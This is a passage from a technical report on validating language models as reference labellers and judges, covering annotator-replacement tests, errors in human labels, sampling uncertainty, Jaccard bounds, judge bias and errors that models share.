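2. The evaluator sets one person's labels aside. For each item, the evaluator scores how well that person's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how well the model's label does. With simple labels, the score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same one.
3. The evaluator works out the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count for both.
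4. A paired t-test then determines whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person and adjusts the results for the number of tests, since running several makes a lucky win more likely.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For lists of extracted items, the evaluator can use a similarity measure such as Jaccard similarity or F1 as the score in step 2.

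The allowance, ε, greatly affects the result. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the model and a person tie on 70, the model does better on 12, and the person does better on 18. The model then does at least as well as the person on 82% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%. With ε at 0.2, the test is whether the model is less than 20 points behind, and it passes easily (p is about 0.006). With ε at 0.1, the limit is 10 points, and the same labels aren't enough for the model to pass (p is about 0.23).

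A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than every person in the comparison. That may be acceptable if the alternative is hiring one more annotator. It is less reassuring when the model's labels will serve as the correct answers, because errors in a reference are just as harmful when the labels are cheap. The test also compares the model with individuals, whereas a good human reference combines the work of several people, so a model that is as good as one annotator can still be worse than a majority vote of three annotators.

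Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. But with the simplest prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench, one of the datasets that Zheng and colleagues had used to support LLM judges. Results also varied within datasets. All the models that could read images passed on the colours of skin lesions, but they had trouble with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. An extraction task with several fields therefore needs a separate test for each field.

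The procedure works only if the same people label all the items, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The model passes if the evaluator can be 95% confident that the swap increases disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. For instance, if people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the swap may lower alpha by up to 0.04.

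Omar and colleagues ran this test on 201 model-dataset combinations, with models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and versions of GPT-5.6. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of the 201. Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 95, but trying up to five prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied by task, from the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to persuasiveness and hate speech, where none did.

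One of their datasets consists of labelled pictures with known correct answers, so it can be used to check whether the test makes the right decisions. People were 94% accurate on it. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is meaningless if people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy label with another changes nothing. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

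### Where models match people and where they fall short

Extracting information from medical notes is one of the tasks models do well. Chen (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, gave 12 models the clinic notes of 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar the lungs. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had been in hospital with breathing problems. Three specialist physicians, who did not see the models' answers, answered the same questions separately and then met to agree on a final answer to each.

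The physicians were 96.2% accurate on average when measured against those final answers. Seven of the models didn't differ significantly from them, with accuracies from 95.5% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97.5% for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The other five were significantly worse, at 70.2% to 94.4%. Chen points out that the comparison favours the physicians, because they were scored against a consensus they had reached themselves. Before the test began, a physician had refined the prompts on ten other patients' notes, so none of the 100 test notes were used for tuning.

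The 97.5% is an average over questions that varied widely in difficulty. Almost every model was nearly perfect at identifying whether a patient had sarcoidosis, a disease that doctors usually confirm with a biopsy and record clearly. Accuracy was generally between 80% and 90% on whether breathing symptoms had got worse, partly because some notes contradicted themselves, for example by recording a worsening cough in one section and "clinically stable" in another. When gpt-oss-120b had to name the type of lung disease instead of answering yes or no, its accuracy fell to 91.1%.

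A low agreement score may also mean that the model and the people had different instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a person marked 900 chatbot answers to factual questions as containing a hallucination or not, counting only false statements. Seven language models then marked the same answers, using different prompts. One prompt's rule was to count any claim that a short reference answer didn't support. If the reference answer is "Paris", this rule makes "Paris, the capital of France" a hallucination, although it is true.

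With that mismatched prompt, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.30 with the annotator on complete answers, compared with 0.79 when the prompt used the annotator's definition. It made 385 errors over all 900 answers under the mismatched prompt, and 381 of them were good answers that it marked as hallucinations. The same change in prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's kappa only from 0.80 to 0.81. An evaluator who tried only the mismatched prompt would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't do the task.

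Agreement also depended on whether the answers were complete. A length limit cut off 258 of them partway through. On these, GPT-5.4's kappa with the better prompt was only 0.56, and all seven models did worse than on complete answers. A second human annotator also agreed less with the main one on cut-off answers, with a kappa of 0.75 compared with 0.83 on complete ones. GPT-5.4 was close to this human baseline on complete answers but well below it on cut-off ones.

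Valjakka and colleagues attribute the drop more to length than to the missing endings. The three best models disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and on 18–19% of the longest complete answers. An audit sample of short documents would overstate how well a reference model does on long ones.

Models do much worse on some tasks that call for expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

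### Errors in the human labels

All these comparisons depend on the quality of the human labels. Bad labels can make people look like a weak baseline, as happened in a study of Czech and Slovak news comments. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, had two people extract the factual claims worth checking from each of 120 comments, with nine annotators in all. To compare two lists of claims, they paired up the claims and had a language model score how similar each pair was. On a scale of 0 to 100, people scored 47.7 against each other and GPT-4o mini scored 49 against people, so the model appeared to be closer to people than people were to one another.

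Makaiová and colleagues then left out each annotator in turn and found that one had misunderstood part of the task. Without that person's labels, people scored 51.8 against each other and GPT-4o mini scored 49.8, which reversed the result. The real gap was probably wider, because the method still favoured the model. For each comment, the researchers compared the model with both annotators and kept the higher score, whereas each annotator could only be compared with the other.

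Human errors also reduce a good model's apparent accuracy. Suppose a person labels 1,000 items yes or no and gets 100 wrong, while a model gets 40 wrong, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Both will be right on about 864 items and both wrong on about 4, so they will agree on about 868. Scored against the person's labels, the model will appear to be about 86.8% accurate, although its true accuracy is 96%.

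Published benchmarks can contain wrong labels too. While testing models on public extraction datasets, Goh and Mueller (2025) noticed that many of the models' "errors" were mistakes in the answer key. *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* describes wrong or inconsistent labels in collections of financial news, leases and texts containing personal details. It gives examples but no error rates, so it is hard to say how much the mistakes affected scores. Goh and Mueller also work for a company that sells software for finding such mistakes. Specialists make errors as well. In Chen's study, the physicians sometimes missed details buried in long notes or didn't follow the instructions.

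The usual remedy is to have an expert who didn't do the original labelling adjudicate the disagreements. The expert reads the document and both answers, in random order, and decides which is right. The expert shouldn't be told which answer came from the model, since that could sway the decision either way. In the example above, the expert would review only the 132 disputed items, siding with the model on 96 and with the person on 36. Adding the 96 to the 868 agreed items gives the model an accuracy of 96.4%, which is close to its true accuracy.

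The small remaining error comes from the four items that the person and the model both got wrong, which the expert never sees. There will be more of these if the two tend to make the same mistakes, so it is worth having the expert also check some of the items they agreed on.

The timing of the adjudication also matters. Chen's physicians settled their answers before anyone compared them with the models'. This kept the models from influencing the consensus, but a model would lose credit for finding something all three physicians had missed. Chen adds that a group discussion can favour the most senior person's view, and suggests an independent fourth reader instead. In the most careful design, people would first agree on their labels without seeing the model's, and an outside expert would then review the remaining disagreements blind.

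### The uncertainty in a check of 100 items

Even with perfect human labels, a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a model agrees with people on 90 of 100 randomly chosen items, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

- 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.90 ± 0.06

So the model's agreement on the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. If two people agree 92% of the time, this check can't show whether the model is better or worse than they are. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items.

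The same calculation gives a margin of about ten points for the 60% in *TASTE*, which has 92 pairs. That result is barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly below the human estimate of 77%. For the 110 papers that Yang and colleagues checked, the margin on the models' 77.3% is about eight points.

Samples of this size are large enough for the annotator tests because the tests only have to rule out a fairly large deficit. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, models that were truly better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Fewer than 5% of the worse models passed at any sample size.

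F1 has a similar margin. In simulations by Carpentier and colleagues with 100 distinct items, the 95% interval was about 0.09 wide when the true F1 was 0.9, and about 0.16 wide when it was 0.7. These figures assume that the items are independent, but items from the same document usually aren't, because a model that misreads a table may get every item in it wrong.

For the children's scans, treating the 249 abnormalities as independent gives an interval of 0.78 to 0.86 around the agreement of 0.82. Carpentier and colleagues resampled whole patients, which keeps each child's abnormalities together, and got an interval nearly twice as wide, 0.74 to 0.89. Evaluators should likewise resample whole documents. For the same reason, 100 items from 100 documents usually give a more precise estimate than 100 items from 10.

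## What a high agreement figure leaves open

Even if we knew exactly how well the reference model agrees with people, a candidate's agreement with people could still vary widely. If the reference model's Jaccard similarity with people is 0.90 and a candidate scores 0.85 against the reference model, the candidate's similarity with people could be as low as 0.75 or as high as 0.95.

### The range of possible true scores

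These limits come from the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, which is the share of the distinct items in two lists that only one of them contains. It obeys the triangle inequality, as distances on a map do: going from one town to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. With C for the candidate's list, R for the reference model's and H for the human one:

- 1 − J(C, H) ≤ [1 − J(C, R)] + [1 − J(R, H)]

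The proof counts the items that appear in at least one of the three lists but not in both C and H. If exactly one of C and H has the item, R must differ from one of them. If neither has it, then R does, and R differs from both. So the number of differences between C and R, plus the number between R and H, is at least the number of these items. Dividing all the counts by the number of distinct items in the three lists together understates the distances from C to R and from R to H, and overstates the distance from C to H, so the inequality also holds for the true distances. *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) traces proofs of this kind back to 1971 and 1972. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives another proof, which also covers lists with repeated items.

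The inequality works for any side of the triangle, which gives a lower and an upper limit:

- J(C, H) ≥ J(C, R) + J(R, H) − 1
- J(C, H) ≤ 1 − |J(C, R) − J(R, H)|

The candidate's true similarity with people therefore can't differ from its measured score by more than 1 − J(R, H), which is 0.10 here.

The lower limit can be reached if the reference model lists 100 items, people list 90 of them, and the candidate lists 85 of the 100, including all ten that people left out. The candidate and the people then share 75 items out of 100. The upper limit can be reached if people list 100 items, the reference model misses ten, and the candidate misses five others. The candidate then scores 0.85 against the reference model and 0.95 against people. In the earlier example, W's true score of 0.58 was close to the bottom of its range (0.55 to 0.91), and V's true score of 1.00 was at the top of its range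 (0.64 to 1.00).

With two candidates, one score can be 0.10 too high and the other 0.10 too low, so the ranking is certain only if the scores differ by more than 0.20. Suppose again that people list 100 items and the reference model finds 90 of them. One candidate returns the same 90 and scores 1.00. Another finds the ten that the reference model missed but misses nine others, so it scores 0.81. The second candidate is slightly better, because its true similarity with people is 0.91 and the first candidate's is 0.90. To be certain of the ranking when two scores differ by 0.05, the evaluator would need a reference model whose similarity with people is above 0.975.

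### When the limits apply

Both comparisons have to cover the same documents. The inequality holds for each document, so it also holds for averages over documents. It holds for pooled counts too. When the check covers only a small audit sample, its result is an estimate, and the uncertainty widens the range. If the true value of J(R, H) could be 0.84 instead of 0.90, the candidate in the opening example could be as low as 0.69.

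The matching rule also has to be exact and consistent. Suppose two names match when they share at least half of their distinct words. The reference model's "labour force survey" then matches both a person's "labour survey" and a candidate's "labour force". But "labour survey" and "labour force" share only one word of three, so they don't match. If this is the only item in a document, the reference model agrees perfectly with the person and the candidate scores perfectly against the reference model, but the candidate's true score against the person's answer is zero.

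The limits don't work for F1. *Dice Semimetric Losses* (Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues, 2023) notes that 1 − F1 satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, in which the sum of the two distances is multiplied by a fixed factor greater than 1. If people list only a debt default, the candidate lists only a lawsuit and the reference model lists both, then the reference model's F1 against people and the candidate's F1 against the reference model are both 0.67. Treating 1 − F1 as a distance would imply that the candidate's F1 against people is at least 0.33, but it is actually zero.

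An evaluator whose F1 scores come from pooled counts can convert them to Jaccard similarity, find the limits on the true similarity, and convert those limits back to F1. For F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.85, this gives a true F1 between 0.72 and 0.96.

### Judge bias and the agreement rate

When the task is to choose one label per document or field, each answer is simply right or wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, derive a parallel result for this case. Each answer has a true score, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It also has a proxy score from the "judge", which can be a reference model: 1 if the answer matches the reference model's, and 0 if it doesn't. They define two quantities:

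- Judge bias = average proxy score − average true score
- Agreement rate = share of answers whose proxy score equals their true score

The two scores can differ because a wrong answer is marked right or a right answer is marked wrong. The disagreement rate is the sum of the shares of these two mistakes, and the judge bias is the first share minus the second. A high agreement rate limits the total number of mistakes, but the bias also depends on how evenly they are split between the two kinds.

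Suppose a candidate gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and the agreement rate is 90%, so 100 answers have the wrong proxy score. The candidate's apparent accuracy is 90% if all 100 are wrong answers that got credit, 70% if all 100 are right answers that lost credit, and the correct 80% only if the mistakes split evenly. Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows more generally that an agreement rate of r is compatible with a bias of 1 − r in either direction, as long as the candidate has enough right or wrong answers for the reference model to misjudge.

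At an agreement rate of r, one candidate's score could be too high by 1 − r while another's is too low by 1 − r. Without further assumptions, the ranking is reliable only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, as with a Jaccard similarity of 0.90, the difference must exceed 20 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and reliably ranking two that are two points apart would take an agreement rate above 99% for both.

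The second requirement matters because the agreement rate can vary between candidates. For yes-or-no questions, the rate equals the reference model's accuracy. With more than two answer choices it can be higher, because a candidate correctly gets no credit when it and the reference model give different wrong answers. An evaluator who has checked only the reference model's accuracy therefore knows the minimum agreement rate, but not whether the mistakes raise or lower a candidate's score.

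Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the errors in their models' answers were false positives, partly by design, to avoid missing relevant papers. Using those answers as the reference would reward a candidate for repeating the false positives and penalize one that correctly answered "no" on the same papers.

### Better candidates with lower scores

A bias that was the same for every candidate would leave the ranking intact. Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes a case in which the bias depends on quality so strongly that it reverses the ranking. In that case, each question has two possible answers, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions that the reference model gets right, plus some that it gets wrong.

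Suppose the reference model answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and every candidate matches it on those 800. On the other 200, a candidate matches the reference model only by making the same mistake, so each correct answer lowers its agreement figure.

| Candidate | Correct answers | Matches with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 950 |
| B | 900 | 900 |
| C | 1,000 | 800 |

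In general, when a candidate is strictly better than the reference model, its apparent accuracy is 1 plus the reference model's accuracy minus the candidate's true accuracy, so the best of these candidates ranks last.

Real candidates rarely improve on a reference model so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the better of two classifiers tends to be right on most of the items the worse one gets right. They illustrate the problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. GPT-4 was 84% accurate on the test, and they used its answers to score Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and two fictitious improved versions, made by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5% and 10%. GPT-4's labels heavily distorted the ranking.

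Their second illustration uses only real models. They scored the ten most accurate models on a public leaderboard in July 2024 against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate. The ranking changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse. A full reversal is less likely when questions have four answer options, because two models that are both wrong often choose different answers, and a candidate that corrects such an error doesn't lose a match.

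### The reference as a ceiling

The same problem appears gradually as candidates approach the quality of a fixed reference. With a reference model whose Jaccard similarity with people is 0.90, the possible true scores are:

| Candidate's score against the reference model | Lowest possible true score | Highest possible true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
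| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the reference model agrees with human labels on 90% of items, a candidate that scores above 0.90 against the reference must share some of its errors. Above that point, a higher score means a lower maximum possible agreement with human labels. An evaluator should look for the shared errors before ranking the candidate first.

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that this ceiling makes language models unfit to write answer keys. He works at NIST, the American standards agency, which runs an annual evaluation of search systems called TREC. TREC's assessors decide which documents are relevant to a query, and the organisers score each system by how well it finds them. If a model makes those decisions instead, Soboroff argues, any system that improves on the model will seem worse than it is, because the key will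 omit the relevant documents that the model missed or mark them as irrelevant.

An experiment that Soboroff and two colleagues published in 2001 shows this effect in an extreme form. They took the documents that competing systems had retrieved and marked a random selection as relevant. With these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that documents many systems had found were more likely to be truly relevant, so the random labels in effect rewarded systems for finding what the others found. The best systems lost credit for finding relevant documents that the others had missed.

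Soboroff also predicts that each new model will score lower than the one before it, which is too strong for candidates well below the ceiling. A model that makes many errors where the reference model is right can still raise its score by correcting them. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) expects that in practice small, fast models will usually do the work and larger ones will judge them. But if an evaluator keeps the same reference for years, new candidates will eventually reach the ceiling.

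*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* points out that human references have a ceiling too, since human labels can't show when a model has surpassed human quality. Soboroff accepts this and considers human performance the right ideal for a search engine. That argument is weaker for extraction, where an answer such as a loan amount is a fact about the contract, regardless of who reads it.

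Giving the reference model information that the candidates lack can raise the ceiling. Soboroff allows for a model trained on human labels for the same queries, and notes that pooling the findings of many systems gives a better result than any single system. Kummer's list of red flags had this advantage because it drew on every candidate's findings, but this also risked making the evaluation circular.

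### Why rankings often survive

The limits above describe the worst case, and reference models can do much better. Dorner and colleagues show this with an artificial judge that gives the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. The rankings were almost unchanged. With four options, a candidate's right answer matches this judge 60% of the time, and a wrong answer matches it about 13% of the time. A candidate that is 90% accurate will therefore score about 55%, and one that is 80% accurate about 51%. Both scores are far too low and the gap has halved, but the order is right, given enough questions. High agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct ranking. Rankings go wrong when the judge's errors favour some candidates over others.

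Search evaluations provide the most evidence about real rankings. Researchers usually compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order is identical and falls by 0.02 for every 1% of system pairs that are in the opposite order. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that models often give higher grades than humans on average, but that system rankings based on model labels and human labels typically have a tau above 0.85.

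*Conversational Gold* (2025) tested something closer to extraction. People extracted 2,279 short facts that good answers to users' questions should contain, and a model extracted 6,680. Only 144 of the model's facts matched a human one exactly, though 4,189 matched in part. Counting only exact matches, the Jaccard similarity is below 0.02, so the triangle inequality guarantees almost nothing. Yet when systems were ranked by how many facts from each set they found, the two rankings had a tau of 0.731, which means they ordered about 13% of system pairs differently.

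*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) makes the strongest case for model labels. It compared human and automatic labels for systems entered in TREC 2024 and found a tau of 0.89. It concluded that automatic labels can replace human ones for comparing whole systems, and that human help for the model brought no obvious benefit.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) disputes this conclusion using the same data. Some of the 75 systems were so poor that any method would have put them near the bottom, which raises tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of pairs switched order. The system that came first with automatic labels would have been fifth with human ones. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of this could be noise, since people had judged only 27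 queries.

A high overall correlation may not show that a model judge can rank the best systems correctly. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found much lower agreement when it gave more weight to the top of the ranking, though its human and model labels covered different queries, which may account for part of the drop. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones, and leaves open whether judges can do so.

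The choice of measure can also matter. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier tests in which model labels preserved the ranking on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but not on precision and recall over the first ten results. Of these measures, precision and recall are the closest to extraction scores.

A reference model is therefore much more useful for discarding poor extraction models than for choosing between the last two candidates. That choice requires human labels, unless the evaluator would accept either model.

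### Failures that an average hides

A reference model can rank whole systems well while being unreliable on individual documents. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) also scored answers by the facts they contained. When a model both wrote the list of facts and decided which answers contained them, the ranking of whole systems was close to the human one, but tau within a single topic averaged only 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when people edited the list and the model did only the matching. The paper warns that its method isn't suitable for finding what is wrong with an individual answer.

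Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out over many topics. Errors that always occur on the same kind of item don't cancel, and they can still go unnoticed in the overall figure. If debt defaults make up 2% of the items in a collection and the reference model misses every one, its recall could still be 98%. A candidate that never reports a default isn't penalized, while one that finds them all gets a false positive for each.

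*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that treating a judge's outputs as correct can bias the results, especially when the judge is better on some parts of the test set than on others. Even with a separate check for each field, a small random audit sample contains few rare items. If defaults appear in 2% of documents, a sample of 100 documents will contain two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The evaluator may have to look for extra examples, and should keep them separate from the random sample when calculating overall agreement.

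### Consistency and correctness

Some evaluators test a reference model by running it twice on the same documents and comparing the outputs. This measures consistency but not accuracy, because a model that misreads "thousands" as "millions" in every table will produce the same wrong labels both times.

Inconsistent verdicts do reveal errors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) found that a model judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. If each item has one correct verdict and two runs differ on 16% of items, at least one run must be wrong on each of those items, so the runs' average error rate is at least 8%. Matching verdicts don't limit the error rate in this way, because two identical runs could be right about everything or wrong about everything.

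Running the model several times and taking the majority answer removes some random errors but leaves the errors the model makes every time. Random errors tend to do the least damage to a ranking, as the artificial judge with 60% accuracy showed.

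## Errors that models share

Errors in a reference distort scores the most when candidates repeat them. In the worked example, W got credit for the false item x only because the reference model had returned it too. When each document needs one label, the candidate's score is off by the judge bias, which is the share of documents where the candidate repeats the reference model's error minus the share where it corrects the error.

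Suppose each of 1,000 documents needs one of four labels. The reference model gets 900 right and the candidate gets 800 right. The candidate's true accuracy is 80%, but its apparent accuracy depends on how its 200 errors overlap with the reference model's 100.

| Overlap between the errors | Both wrong | Both wrong, same label | Both right | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 | 70.0% |
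| As expected from independent models | 20 | 7 | 720 | 72.7% |
| Substantial | 60 | 36 | 760 | 79.6% |
| Candidate repeats every reference error | 100 | 100 | 800 | 90.0% |

The third row is almost right only because the 36 repeated errors nearly cancel out the 40 corrections.

Shared omissions in open-ended extraction inflate the score too, and they are hard to notice because the missing item appears in neither list.

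### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured this overlap on two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong, since two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right.

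When both models answered a Hugging Face question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Most of these questions have ten options. On Helm, where every question has four options, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Random picking is a weak baseline for how often models share errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models could choose the same wrong option without being similar in any other way. The cause matters for explaining the errors, but a candidate that matches the strong model's wrong answer gets credit regardless.

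Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs shared the most errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where many models are adaptations of the same few base models, having the same architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

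This is awkward for evaluators, who want both the reference model and the candidate to be accurate. Company names also don't reliably show which models are related. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An evaluator who used one to score the other would, in effect, be scoring a model against itself.

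### The effect on scores

Kim and colleagues tested how these overlaps affect an evaluation by treating the answers of each company's most accurate model on Helm as the truth. They compared every other model's apparent accuracy with its real accuracy. Each reference model made less accurate models look better than they were and more accurate models look worse. This happens because more accurate models more often correctly answer questions the reference model got wrong, and those answers are marked as errors.

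Models from the reference model's company often gained more than others of similar accuracy. An evaluator who used a company's strongest model as the reference would therefore favour that company's cheap model over a rival's. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct labels to measure the error separately for each pair of reference model and candidate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them, even when they come from another company. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate, so they devised CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

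- CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This measure is similar to Cohen's kappa, but it calculates expected agreement from the two models' accuracies instead of from how often they use each label. If their accuracies are a and b and each question has four options, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option.

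For the two models in the table, with accuracies of 90% and 80%, the expected agreement is 0.727. CAPA is −0.10 in the first row, 0 in the second, 0.25 in the third and 0.63 in the last. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in two formats, multiple-choice and free-text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

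Across all the models, the correlation between a judge's marks and CAPA averaged 0.84. Some of that reflects quality, since more accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, and a model may do relatively better or worse in free text. Still, these results suggest that choosing a judge that isn't among the candidates doesn't remove the bias.

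### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer ones on 5,003 grading decisions that people had also made, on material that included learners' essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. They compared three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text.

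Seven of the nine datasets use graded scales, and on all seven the four models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Average agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between models and from 0.18 to 0.53 between models and the human labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch also took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these datasets and checked how the three language models had answered. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. This expected rate therefore accounts for shared habits such as marking more harshly than people do. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

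Some of these errors may be defensible. On the datasets with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The models also worked from rewritten grading instructions, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed. Even if both explanations are right, a candidate would still score higher against another model than against people, which is a problem for an evaluator who treats the human labels as the target.

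A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. On the learners' essays, however, they repeated no more errors than expected.

Picking out the most important sentences in a document is a task closer to extraction. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) gave 18 models 120 web pages and compared the models' choices with the sentences that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On a typical page of 70 sentences, each model or reader chose 14. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 of these in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.45), while two readers had 4.1 in common (0.17).

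Much of this overlap comes from the sentences' position and length. After adjusting for both, the two models shared 2.8 more sentences than expected, and the two readers shared 0.6 more. These two models were unusually alike, but after the same adjustment, the median pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did.

This task has no wrong answers, and the models all had the same prompt while the readers had no instructions. But many extraction tasks ask for the "main" claims or "significant" risks. In those tasks, if models share an idea of what matters, it would raise a candidate's F1 without making its output more useful to people. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that the adjusted agreement between models tripled from 2024 models to 2026 models. The models' agreement with readers rose almost as fast, but stopped at about the level of agreement between two readers.

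### Agreement between models as evidence

Researchers sometimes cite agreement between models as evidence that one of them is accurate. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to grade AI replies to questions about photographs by how safe the replies were for particular users. GPT-5's grades had a kappa of 0.680 with human grades, 0.822 with Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.831 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The researchers cited these results together as evidence that GPT-5 is a "reliable and unbiased" judge.

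The comparison with people supports that conclusion to some extent, but the comparison with other models adds little, because shared errors would also produce high agreement. Suppose there are 1,000 items with two equally common labels, and the human labels are all correct. A kappa of 0.68 with the human labels then means that GPT-5 gets 160 items wrong. If another model also gets 160 wrong and the errors are independent, the two models will share about 26 errors and have a kappa of 0.46 with each other. To reach 0.82, they would have to share 115 errors, so in this case their high agreement is a sign that they make the same mistakes.

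Another explanation is more favourable to the judge. If people mislabel 125 of the items, each model mislabels 47, and all these errors are independent, the kappas are again 0.68 between models and people and 0.82 between models. A judge with either 84% or 95% accuracy could therefore produce these kappas.

Agreement between people can help to decide between these explanations. In this simplified setting, with independent errors and equally accurate people, the kappas satisfy:

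- kappa(person, model) = √[kappa(person, person) × kappa(model, model)]

If the favourable explanation were right, the kappa between two people would be only about 0.56. If it is much higher, the models must share at least some of their errors. Sun and colleagues don't report this kappa in their case for the judge.

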